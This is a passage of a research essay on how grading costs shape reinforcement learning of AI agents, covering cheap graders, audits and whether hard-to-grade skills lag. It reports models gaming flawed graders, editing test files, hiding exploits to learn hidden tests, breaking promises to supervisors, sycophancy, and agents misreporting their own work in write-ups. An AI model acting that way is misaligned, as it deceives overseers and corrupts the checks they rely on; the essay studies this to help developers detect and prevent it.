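Stopping a group early saves a limited number of steps because the group has already taken ten actions by then. Stopping 21 groups with 20 actions left saves 14% of all steps, and even a perfect rule would save only 26%. Over four training runs, the method reduced total time by 10.7%. Success on 50 unseen tasks rose by 2.5 percentage points, or just over one task, so the safest conclusion is that stopping these groups did not reduce success.

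If grades were expensive, most of the saving would come from grading less. Suppose each rollout costs $7.50, each grade costs $100, and the developer generates 100 groups of eight rollouts. Stopping 21 groups would save $840 on rollouts and $16,800 on grading, out of $86,000. The developer could also let every attempt finish and grade only one from each group of near-identical results.

It is unclear whether the rule works outside ALFWorld. The game has a small set of commands, so two agents with the same plan type nearly the same thing. But two coding agents can make the same fix with very different commands, and comparing their actions word for word would make them appear to disagree.

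### Branching where the critic has most to learn

A critic can reduce the number of rollouts a developer needs, but its predictions of future reward may be poor on long tasks. A developer can check a prediction by returning to the point in the task where the critic made it, letting the agent continue from there several times, and seeing how often it succeeds. Doing this at every point would be very expensive.

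Jiang, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, choose the points at which one more continuation should reduce the critic's error the most. In their experiments, an agent can resume from any point at which it has summarised its work so far. The priority of each point is

(2e² + (N − 1) × s²) ÷ (N + 1)³

where N is the number of continuations already finished from that point, e² is the expected squared error of the critic's prediction, and s² is the estimated variance of the next result. The priority falls quickly as N rises, so the system does not spend its whole budget in one place.

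For example, suppose that the critic estimates a 90% chance of success at two different points, and the system has run one continuation from each. One continuation failed and the other succeeded. At the point where the continuation failed, e² is 0.285 and the priority is 0.071, compared with 0.018 and 0.005 at the other point. Another continuation is therefore about 16 times as valuable at the point where the first one failed.

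With a 9-billion-parameter model, *FOCUS* answered 55.4% of held-out questions on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult research questions, compared with 48.2% for GRPO. On DeonticBench, where agents apply statutes to individual cases, *FOCUS* scored 56.5% and GRPO scored 52.4%, but the gap shrank to two points with a 27-billion-parameter model. On LocBench, a test of finding the code responsible for a bug, the two methods tied on one measure and *FOCUS* led by 2.3 points on the other.

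Much of the benefit comes from choosing the points well. When Jiang and colleagues chose them at random on DeonticBench, the method scored 52.7%, about the same as GRPO. But their exact formula may not be essential, because an earlier method that favours points likely to lead to both successes and failures scored 55.9%.

*FOCUS* had the same generation budget per update as GRPO, so it made better use of rollouts but didn't reduce computation. It probably requires more grades. A continuation that begins halfway through a task is shorter than a full attempt, so the same budget produces more finished attempts to grade. This is worthwhile when a program or a small model does the grading, but not when an expert does.

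The method also requires going back to an earlier state. This is easy with a fixed collection of documents, but a developer cannot rewind a live website or return a chemical sample to its condition before an experiment.

### Grading every action

The opposite strategy is to buy far more grades and make each one extremely cheap. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, did this with JEV, a commercial decision model. Decision models answer a question with a choice or a probability instead of writing text, which makes them fast and inexpensive. After each rollout, JEV read the whole trajectory and estimated, for every action, the probability that it had helped to achieve the goal. The system added these scores to the usual reward for the outcome:

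advantage = outcome advantage + 0.5 × (action's score − group's average score)

Useful actions in a failed attempt can therefore receive more credit than useless ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 82.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO with outcome rewards alone. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it succeeded on 71.4% of tasks, compared with 56.8% for GRPO. Liu and colleagues took the GRPO results from an earlier paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap.

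The wording of the question mattered as much as the number of grades. When JEV instead estimated after each action whether the task would succeed, the ALFWorld score was only 69.3%. Because JEV could see how the attempt ended, it gave nearly the same score to every action in it, which added little to the outcome reward. JEV's grades could be useful even though it completed only 42.9% of the tasks when it chose the actions itself, because a useful step is easier to recognise once its consequences are visible.

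Grading cost between $22 and $30 per training run of 19,200 rollouts, or between 0.12 and 0.16 cents per rollout. Each rollout had at most 30 actions in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. If every rollout had used all its actions, 1,000 action scores would have cost between 4 and 9 cents. Many rollouts must have been shorter, so the true cost per score was higher, perhaps twice as high if rollouts used half of their actions.

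Longer tasks would cost much more to grade, because every score requires reading the whole trajectory. If an attempt has ten times as many actions, JEV has to give ten times as many scores and read about ten times as much text for each, so the cost rises about a hundredfold. For an attempt with 300 actions and 500,000 tokens, it would have to read 150 million tokens. At JEV's price of 4.2 cents per million, that would cost $6.30, nearly as much as the $7.50 that Erdil and colleagues estimate for generating the attempt. At $3 per million, it would cost $450. Processing the trajectory once and reusing that work for all 300 scores would sharply reduce both grading costs.

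## Cheap substitutes and how agents exploit them

A developer who can't afford to send every attempt to a trusted grader can score them all with a cheaper one. The natural check is to compare the two graders' verdicts on a sample of attempts, but a cheaper grader that does well in this comparison can still ruin a training run.

### One real pass in three

Suppose that 5% of an agent's attempts succeed, and that a cheap grader passes 95% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The grader is right 90% of the time, but out of 1,000 attempts, it passes about 48 successes and 95 failures, so only a third of the attempts it passes are successes.

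The harm depends on which failures the grader passes. In a large GRPO group with these numbers, a pass has an advantage of +2.45 and a fail has −0.41. If the grader's errors are random, an actual success gets an average advantage of +2.31 and an actual failure gets −0.12, so the agent still learns to do the task.

Suppose the 95 false passes share a feature, such as a closing message claiming that every check succeeded, and the grader always passes attempts that include it. Each false pass earns +2.45, slightly more than a real success, and there are nearly twice as many false passes as real successes. Training therefore reinforces the message about twice as strongly as it reinforces doing the task, and each update makes the message more common.

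Gupta and Joshi (2026) draw the same distinction in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false passes can stop progress or make performance collapse if the model can learn to trigger them.

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) tested both kinds of error by training a small model on school mathematics. Flipping 10% of the grader's verdicts at random did almost no harm, with two runs keeping 91% and 106% of the improvement from a correct grader. Runs with a grader that checked only the answer's format kept 30% and 16%. Higher rates of random error are riskier because some models tolerate them badly. Gupta and Joshi report that one Qwen model still learned well when 40% of questions had flipped rewards, while a Llama model collapsed at 30%.

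The survey also describes an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in a grader. When the grader passed any answer containing the word "python", the trained model's true accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when trained with a sound grader. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another study, a model trained against a flawed judge replaced 94% of its answers with the phrase "Thought Process:".

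Few ordinary answers consist of that phrase, so a sample of them would be unlikely to reveal the flaw. Training exposes it because the model makes many thousands of attempts and repeats whatever scores well.

### The true score peaks and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how exploitation of a reward model develops over a training run. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, trained language models on the smaller models' scores, and then checked the results with the large one.

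The small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. In reinforcement learning, the true score followed

true score = d × (α − β × log d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants for a given reward model. The true score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α barely changed. If α is 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises the best true score from 1.36 to 1.79. A better proxy allows more training before the true score starts to fall. More labels also helped, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

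*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with model judges. The researchers, at Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, once with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. Three frontier models then re-graded the answers, and the researchers counted a credit from the training judge as wrong if all three rejected it.

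| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that wrongly credited a criterion, before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Share of newly earned credits that were wrong, during training | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Best HealthBench score | 0.293, at step 200 | 0.316, at the final checkpoint |

With the cheap judge, the model lost a quarter of its HealthBench improvement between steps 200 and 450, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. In many of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as by giving one of two required facts. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, but the cheap judge also wrongly gave credit increasingly often when they used it to train larger models.

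The early improvement may help explain why Liu, Harrington and colleagues found GPT-4o-mini to be the best of their five judges. A cheap judge that is good enough for a short run can still be harmful in a longer one.

In some cases, performance does not improve even early in training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with judges that did not see the correct answers. The table shows the results on 200 new problems after 150 updates.

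| Grader used in training | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with 1.5 billion parameters | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Judge with 3 billion | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Judge with 7 billion | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Comparison with the known answer | 61% → 65% | – |

Training with the largest judge didn't make the model worse, but it didn't improve it either. One answer that judge accepted was correct until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. Wang also trained a smaller model, which improved little even with the known answers, so the judges may not have been what held that model back.

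These models wrote single answers. The evidence for agents is more limited, but Wan and colleagues found a similar divergence when they trained a computer-use agent with CUAJudge.

### User ratings and GPT-4o

A well-documented commercial case involves a chat model rather than an agent. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used, and the new version was clearly more sycophantic than the old one. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

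According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings cost almost nothing to collect, but users sometimes favour an agreeable answer over a good one. OpenAI believes that the ratings and the update's other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

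The same preference for agreeable answers probably affected the pre-release tests. OpenAI tried the model with a small number of users and got good results on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy and trusted the user data, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

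Low cost makes user ratings attractive as a reward, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI released the model. The company had already paid for the experts' judgement and gave it too little weight. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which takes longer to measure.

### Learning what the grader rewards

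A model can exploit a flaw without any concept of a grader, because some phrase or habit scores well. In July 2026, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published evidence that reinforcement learning can also teach a more general behaviour called *reward-seeking*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

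Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developer wants behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing the model's beliefs:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite.
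2. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on these documents.
3. They fine-tuned another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and measured the difference in behaviour.

They applied this method to four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The documents first concerned harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

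In an honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before the fine-tuning, so the documents did not make it more dishonest. But it would mostly keep its word if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports gave a similar result.

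Exploiting a weak grader seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks where they could modify the test files, and both learned to cheat by modifying them. Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often the original and trained versions of each model used a neutral coding style when the documents said the grader preferred it. For gpt-oss-120b, the average difference was 33 percentage points in the original version and 86 in the one that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding differences were 2 and 15 points.

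The study followed one training run on mostly short programming tasks and did not compare cheap graders with expensive ones, so it cannot show that cheap graders produce more reward-seeking. It does suggest that a model may search for weaknesses in grading instead of finding them by chance. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by the evaluation organisation METR that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. A reward-seeking agent could also behave well only on the attempts it expects a trusted grader to see.

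### What occasional audits buy

A developer can keep the cheap grader and send a random share of attempts to an expensive one. Suppose that an exploit always earns 1 from the cheap grader, and honest work earns 0.3 on average. The developer audits a share q of attempts, and an exploit that is caught gets a reward of −L. Its average reward is then

(1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − q × (1 + L)

The agent no longer gains from the exploit when this falls below 0.3, which happens when q exceeds 0.7 ÷ (1 + L). The table applies this threshold to an expert who charges $100 per audit.

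| Reward for a caught exploit | Audit rate needed | Audit cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | $70 |
| −1 (L = 1) | 35% | $35 |
| −9 (L = 9) | 7% | $7 |

With the heaviest penalty, auditing costs slightly less per attempt than the $7.50 that Erdil and colleagues estimate for generating a long attempt. For a run of 51,200 attempts, the expert's bill falls from $5.1 million to about $360,000. The developer can save more by auditing only the attempts that passed, since an exploit always passes.

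The most important assumption is that an audit always catches the exploit. If audits catch only half, the required rates double to 70% and 14%. If they catch fewer than 35%, even auditing every attempt isn't enough at L = 1. The calculation also assumes that audits never punish honest work, that the agent can't tell which attempts the developer will audit, and that training responds to the average reward.

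Standard GRPO violates the last assumption. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and a single reward of −9 makes that deviation much larger, which weakens the penalty. For example, a group of 16 attempts might contain six exploits, three honest successes and seven honest failures. At L = 9, training stops favouring the exploits only when the audit rate reaches about 18%, compared with 7% under the simple formula. At L = 1, the required rate rises only from 35% to 37%. Heavy penalties therefore reduce the required audit rate less than the simple formula predicts, unless the developer uses a version of GRPO without this division.

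Experiments also favour frequent audits. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares audit rates while holding the product of audit rate and penalty constant. Each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the trained model's win rate in a judge's comparisons by 3.9 percentage points. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), auditing a quarter of accepted answers was enough to make a small model more accurate and less prone to exploits, although the task was only to replace digits by given rules. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues found that using a trusted grader on every tenth training step was enough against mild flaws, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step.

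Studies disagree on whether targeted audits work better than random ones. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), targeted audits almost eliminated cheating on programming problems within about ten steps, while random audits with the same penalty and budget rule left cheating at 36–56%. The targeted audits also used about half as many trusted grades. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, random audits were as efficient as targeted ones. The first study used weak code checks and the second used reward models, so how much targeting helps may depend on how well the developer can predict where exploits will appear.

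A developer also has to keep auditing after the exploit disappears. If the developer cuts audits below the required rate because cheating has become rare, cheating becomes worthwhile for the agent again. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) connects this problem to inspection games, a branch of game theory with a result called the "paradox of penalties". When inspectors choose how often to inspect, a heavier penalty makes them inspect less, and the rate of violations stays the same.

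*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a paper on models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes checks on agents during a large training run. A grader agent compares the attempts in a group and sets the reward of confirmed exploits to zero. Separate audits of trajectories help the developers find and repair weak tasks. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, but this count leaves out undetected exploits. Because the reward for a caught exploit is never negative, the formula requires catching 70% of exploits.

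### Expensive graders have flaws too

Agents can exploit expensive graders too. People are among the most expensive, yet Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. Good tests for software repair cost far more to write than a judge's prompt, but Gupta and Joshi report that an automated attacker found incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks.

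Larger judges are also not reliably more robust. The survey describes an experiment that gave judges empty answers, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters accepted 81% of them on average, while GPT-4o accepted 15% and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6%.

Developers can sometimes repair a cheap grader for little money. Sellers of training tasks already revise their graders many times before a sale. In one study in the survey, an automated process repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. In another, stricter graders cut the exploit rate of tool-using agents from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing their success on the tasks. Fine-tuning judges on known tricks prevented all eight collapses that occurred without it, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the repaired judges 9–31% of the time. Gupta and Joshi caution that researchers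 have tested each defence against exploitable false passes on only one task or a few models.

Some false passes do so little harm that a better grader would barely help. The survey includes a study of programming tasks whose weak tests accepted wrong programs. These false passes inflated the training reward by eight points, but they did not reduce accuracy on new problems or become more common over 800 steps.

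Another inexpensive remedy is to stop training before quality declines. Mahmoud and colleagues had their model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. When they trained with the cheap judge, this gap stopped shrinking at about the time true quality peaked. The measurement requires no outside judge, so a developer could use it to decide when to end a run.

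The same experiments help separate the effects of cost from other causes. Moving from GPT-4o-mini to the more expensive judge greatly reduced wrong credits, so a developer who chooses the cheaper judge to save money knowingly accepts more of them. But the better judge did not remove every problem. When judges from three frontier models used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 86% of questions. Without the rubric, judges from the same three models preferred the original's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

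About 90% of the weight in the rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% went to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided some fault. Adding more of these checks would cost money, because each one gives the judge more work. The larger difficulty is that rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. Even an expensive judge that applies the rubric perfectly will reward answers that mislead in ways the rubric omits.

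## Whether skills that are expensive to grade fall behind

Trusted graders are often too expensive to score every attempt, and training with cheap substitutes can teach an agent the wrong behavior. If these problems hold developers back much, agents should be improving more slowly at skills that are expensive to grade than at skills that are cheap to grade.

### A prediction that could fail

Agents are better at programming than at legal work or research, but grading cost is only one possible reason. A fair test has to compare tasks that are equally difficult for people, and look at how fast agents improve rather than how good they are. One way to write the prediction is

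rate of improvement = a + b × log(cost of a trusted grade ÷ cost of an attempt) + c × difficulty for people

where b is negative. The prediction fails if b is zero or positive, for example if agents get better at legal memos as quickly as at software repairs that take people equally long. The grade has to be one that a developer would trust in training, because a model judge will score almost anything for a few cents.

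The evaluation organisation METR measures agents by their *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the agent completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time horizon, which rests largely on software tasks, doubles about every 3.6 months. If the horizon for a skill that is expensive to grade is an eighth as long, agents are three doublings, or about 11 months, behind on that skill. They are falling further behind if the ratio later drops to, say, a sixteenth. If it stays at an eighth, they remain 11 months behind but improve just as fast, and the prediction that skills expensive to grade fall behind is wrong.

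Human working time is an uneven measure of difficulty, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold improvements. A skill with a horizon of a few minutes could seem to be catching up with software just because its horizon is growing within this easier range.

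Growth rates are still safer to compare than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. A plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

### Why expensive skills can look stagnant

Researchers less often measure skills that are expensive to grade. Even when a task's answers can be checked, finding out how long people take to do it is costly. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. If people also have to grade the results, the cost rises further. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the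 need for mechanical grading biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. Most of the published record of fast progress therefore concerns skills that are cheap to grade, and nobody knows how fast many other skills are improving.

*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out that when work is expensive to grade, people often record only whether it is good enough to use, which can hide progress. Suppose successive models write research proposals worth 40, 50, 60 and 70 points, and a researcher uses only proposals worth at least 75. The researcher rejects all of them and may conclude that the models have not improved.

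Skills that are expensive to grade may also be harder for AI for other reasons. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's view that agents do best on software tasks that are cheap to verify and need few new ideas. These two properties often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. The article also quotes two explanations from METR for agents' strong results on the programming benchmark MirrorCode: the tasks come with a precise, checkable specification, or AI companies already train on similar tasks. A precise specification helps even an agent not trained on such tasks, because it can test its work before submitting it. Agents would then do better on cheaply graded tasks even if grading cost had no effect on training.

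Easy grading may make fast progress on a skill possible without being enough to cause it, since labs buy training tasks for skills that are valuable as well as easy to grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on skills that are harder to check might not have sped up. But it found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a program scores, although it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of problem.

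### Work that people graded by hand

Epoch AI has tested models on the work of its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted each of 11 tasks once, in areas ranging from graphic design to planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. People graded the results by the standards they apply to human work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

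*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models under test. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put so much information in the chart that it was hard to read.

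This contrast is better evidence than a comparison of two benchmarks, because the same organisation graded both kinds of work by hand. It fits the prediction, but the coding and analysis tasks also had clearer instructions, so the confound remains.

In the November round, which tested newer models, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. This is partly because of how Epoch chose its tasks. By October it had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If an evaluator drops each task once a model masters it, models will always fail the tasks that remain.

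GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded tasks, the same as GPT-6 Astra in October, while Fable 5.2 reached 82%, 17 points more than Fable 5.1. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model improved a lot in one release on work that people have to grade. Yet Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so high benchmark scores don't guarantee good results on hand-graded work. With so few tasks, some of the 17-point gap could be due to chance.

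### Research with a $9,000 attempt

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe another Epoch evaluation, InnovationEval. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $9,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, and no internet access. Epoch compared their inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO comes from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

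On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar running times and excluded gains from outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that a method would look good by chance. Fable 5 described the repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them. A program could score the final model, but researchers had to determine whether the score reflected a real improvement.

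These are poor results on a skill that is expensive to train. At $9,000 each, the 51,200 attempts in a modest training run would cost $460 million. Most of that would pay for the attempts themselves rather than for grading, because the agents ran their experiments before they submitted anything. Part of the agents' difficulty was in carrying out known ideas rather than coming up with good ones. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 failed to match the SDPO paper even though they had probably seen it in training, and a model that was given the paper's text also failed. Carrying out a known idea is closer to the engineering that labs already train with cheap grades.

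### Choosing between research proposals

A researcher also has to recognise which ideas are worth pursuing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance and the third below it.

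With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. A model that guessed would reach 60% about one time in 25, and the best of several guessing models would reach it more often, so the November scores don't show that models have become worse at the task. But newer models would be very unlikely to score near 50% if they had come close to the human level of 77%.

Once experts have labelled a pair, marking a model's choice costs nothing, so the expense is a fixed cost. A lab could train on such comparisons, but 92 would be too few, and experts would have to label many more. Even people disagree with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs.

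### Proofs and video games

Mathematics moved much faster over the same months. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and it was in Lean the next day, so a computer could check every step. Later that month, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how long some logic problems take to solve. It also came with a Lean proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

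Easy checking also helps after training, when labs use their models. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, or about a hundred years of agent time. If a program can check proofs, agents can discard bad ones as they go. A search on that scale would be impractical if a mathematician had to check each one. Some of the lead in mathematics may therefore come from how labs use their models, and would exist even if the models had trained on other things.

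Lean cannot check everything mathematicians care about. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross et al., 2026) accepts a computer-checked proof about a theory in particle physics, but objects that OpenAI did not properly credit the human work behind it. Agents may be improving more slowly at giving proper credit, which takes an expert to judge, than at proving theorems.

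Rebuilding old video games is a more modest example. Hobbyists reconstruct a game's source code from the finished program, which used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because a program can compare the result with the original. 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) reports that by October AI was doing so much of the work that decomp.dev, a site for these projects, announced its closure. Here too, the original game makes the result cheap to grade and gives the agent an unusually exact description of what it has to produce.

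Agents can trail people even on tasks that can be graded perfectly at almost no cost. The strategy card game Slay the Spire, for example, ends in a clear win or loss. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty, the best model won 20%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

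### Progress without an answer key

The strongest evidence against the prediction comes from METR. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on three kinds of task. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. Models were also improving on the third kind, tasks that were hard to score.

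In one of the hard-to-score tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged whether the evaluations were good enough for METR's own research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every model had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 was now "borderline above the bar", although the staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations good enough to use. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

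These results show that agents are making some progress at skills that need an expert's grade, but not whether that progress is slower than at other skills. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" gives no doubling time to compare with 3.6 months. METR also had only a few tasks of this kind, and most of the human working times in the new set are estimates.

METR (2026) had already seen uneven abilities in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

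Naam offers evidence that progress is slower in ordinary work. He used data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their employees give to AI to estimate the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time. Faisal gives the results as about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after an adjustment. Naam's estimates from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times as long. At one doubling every 3.6 months, these gaps equal about a year and a half of progress. Naam also found that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies, as the prediction requires.

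But his benchmark figures are extrapolations rather than measurements of the same models on METR's tasks, and four months is a short period. Employees' requests also differ from benchmark tasks, since they may ask for something impossible or leave out information that a colleague would know. Grading cost might explain little of the gap, especially for programming work that existing tests can check.

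### Whether cheap training carries over

Skills that are expensive to grade need not fall behind if training on tasks that are cheap to grade also improves them. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked three AI researchers for the most likely technical reason that AI might fail to transform the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the model developer Zyphra, described a future in which AI is "extremely good at everything that people put into a benchmark" but a lasting gap remains between training environments and the real world. He thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some of the necessary generalisation in practice.

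John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, agreed with Millidge. He added that models' weak judgement and inability to check their own work well enough now limit how much they speed up research. Cheap graders reward these skills least directly. Neither researcher offered a measurement, and both were answering a question about how progress might fail.

People who make training tasks also doubt that skills transfer automatically. Besides the complaint that mathematics tasks improve other abilities less, Barber and Denain heard from a researcher who wanted tasks that "leverage common skills" instead of unrelated ones. If transfer were strong everywhere, labs would have little reason to pay for so many different environments.

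A direct test would train a model only on tasks that are cheap to grade and, before and after training, have experts grade its work on a skill that is expensive to grade. Zhou and colleagues provide partial evidence, because the machine-learning agents they trained on small synthetic tasks also improved on full-size competitions, which are more expensive to grade. However, both kinds of task involve the same skill, and a program graded both.

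The evidence from research reports is less encouraging. The best earlier open agent, trained mainly on short questions, wrote worse reports than *DR Tulu*'s much smaller model did even before reinforcement learning, partly because it left out citations. Rewarding an agent only for correct short answers doesn't train it to cite sources. Such training may help with abilities that both kinds of task need, such as searching well, but do little for habits that only the expensive grader would reward.

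Models have also achieved some things that are expensive to grade. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. OpenAI is very unlikely to have paid nine mathematicians to read every training attempt, so the model must have learned most of what it needed from cheaper grades. GPT-6.2's protein designs may be another example, although specialised models helped with those.

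### Better models as graders

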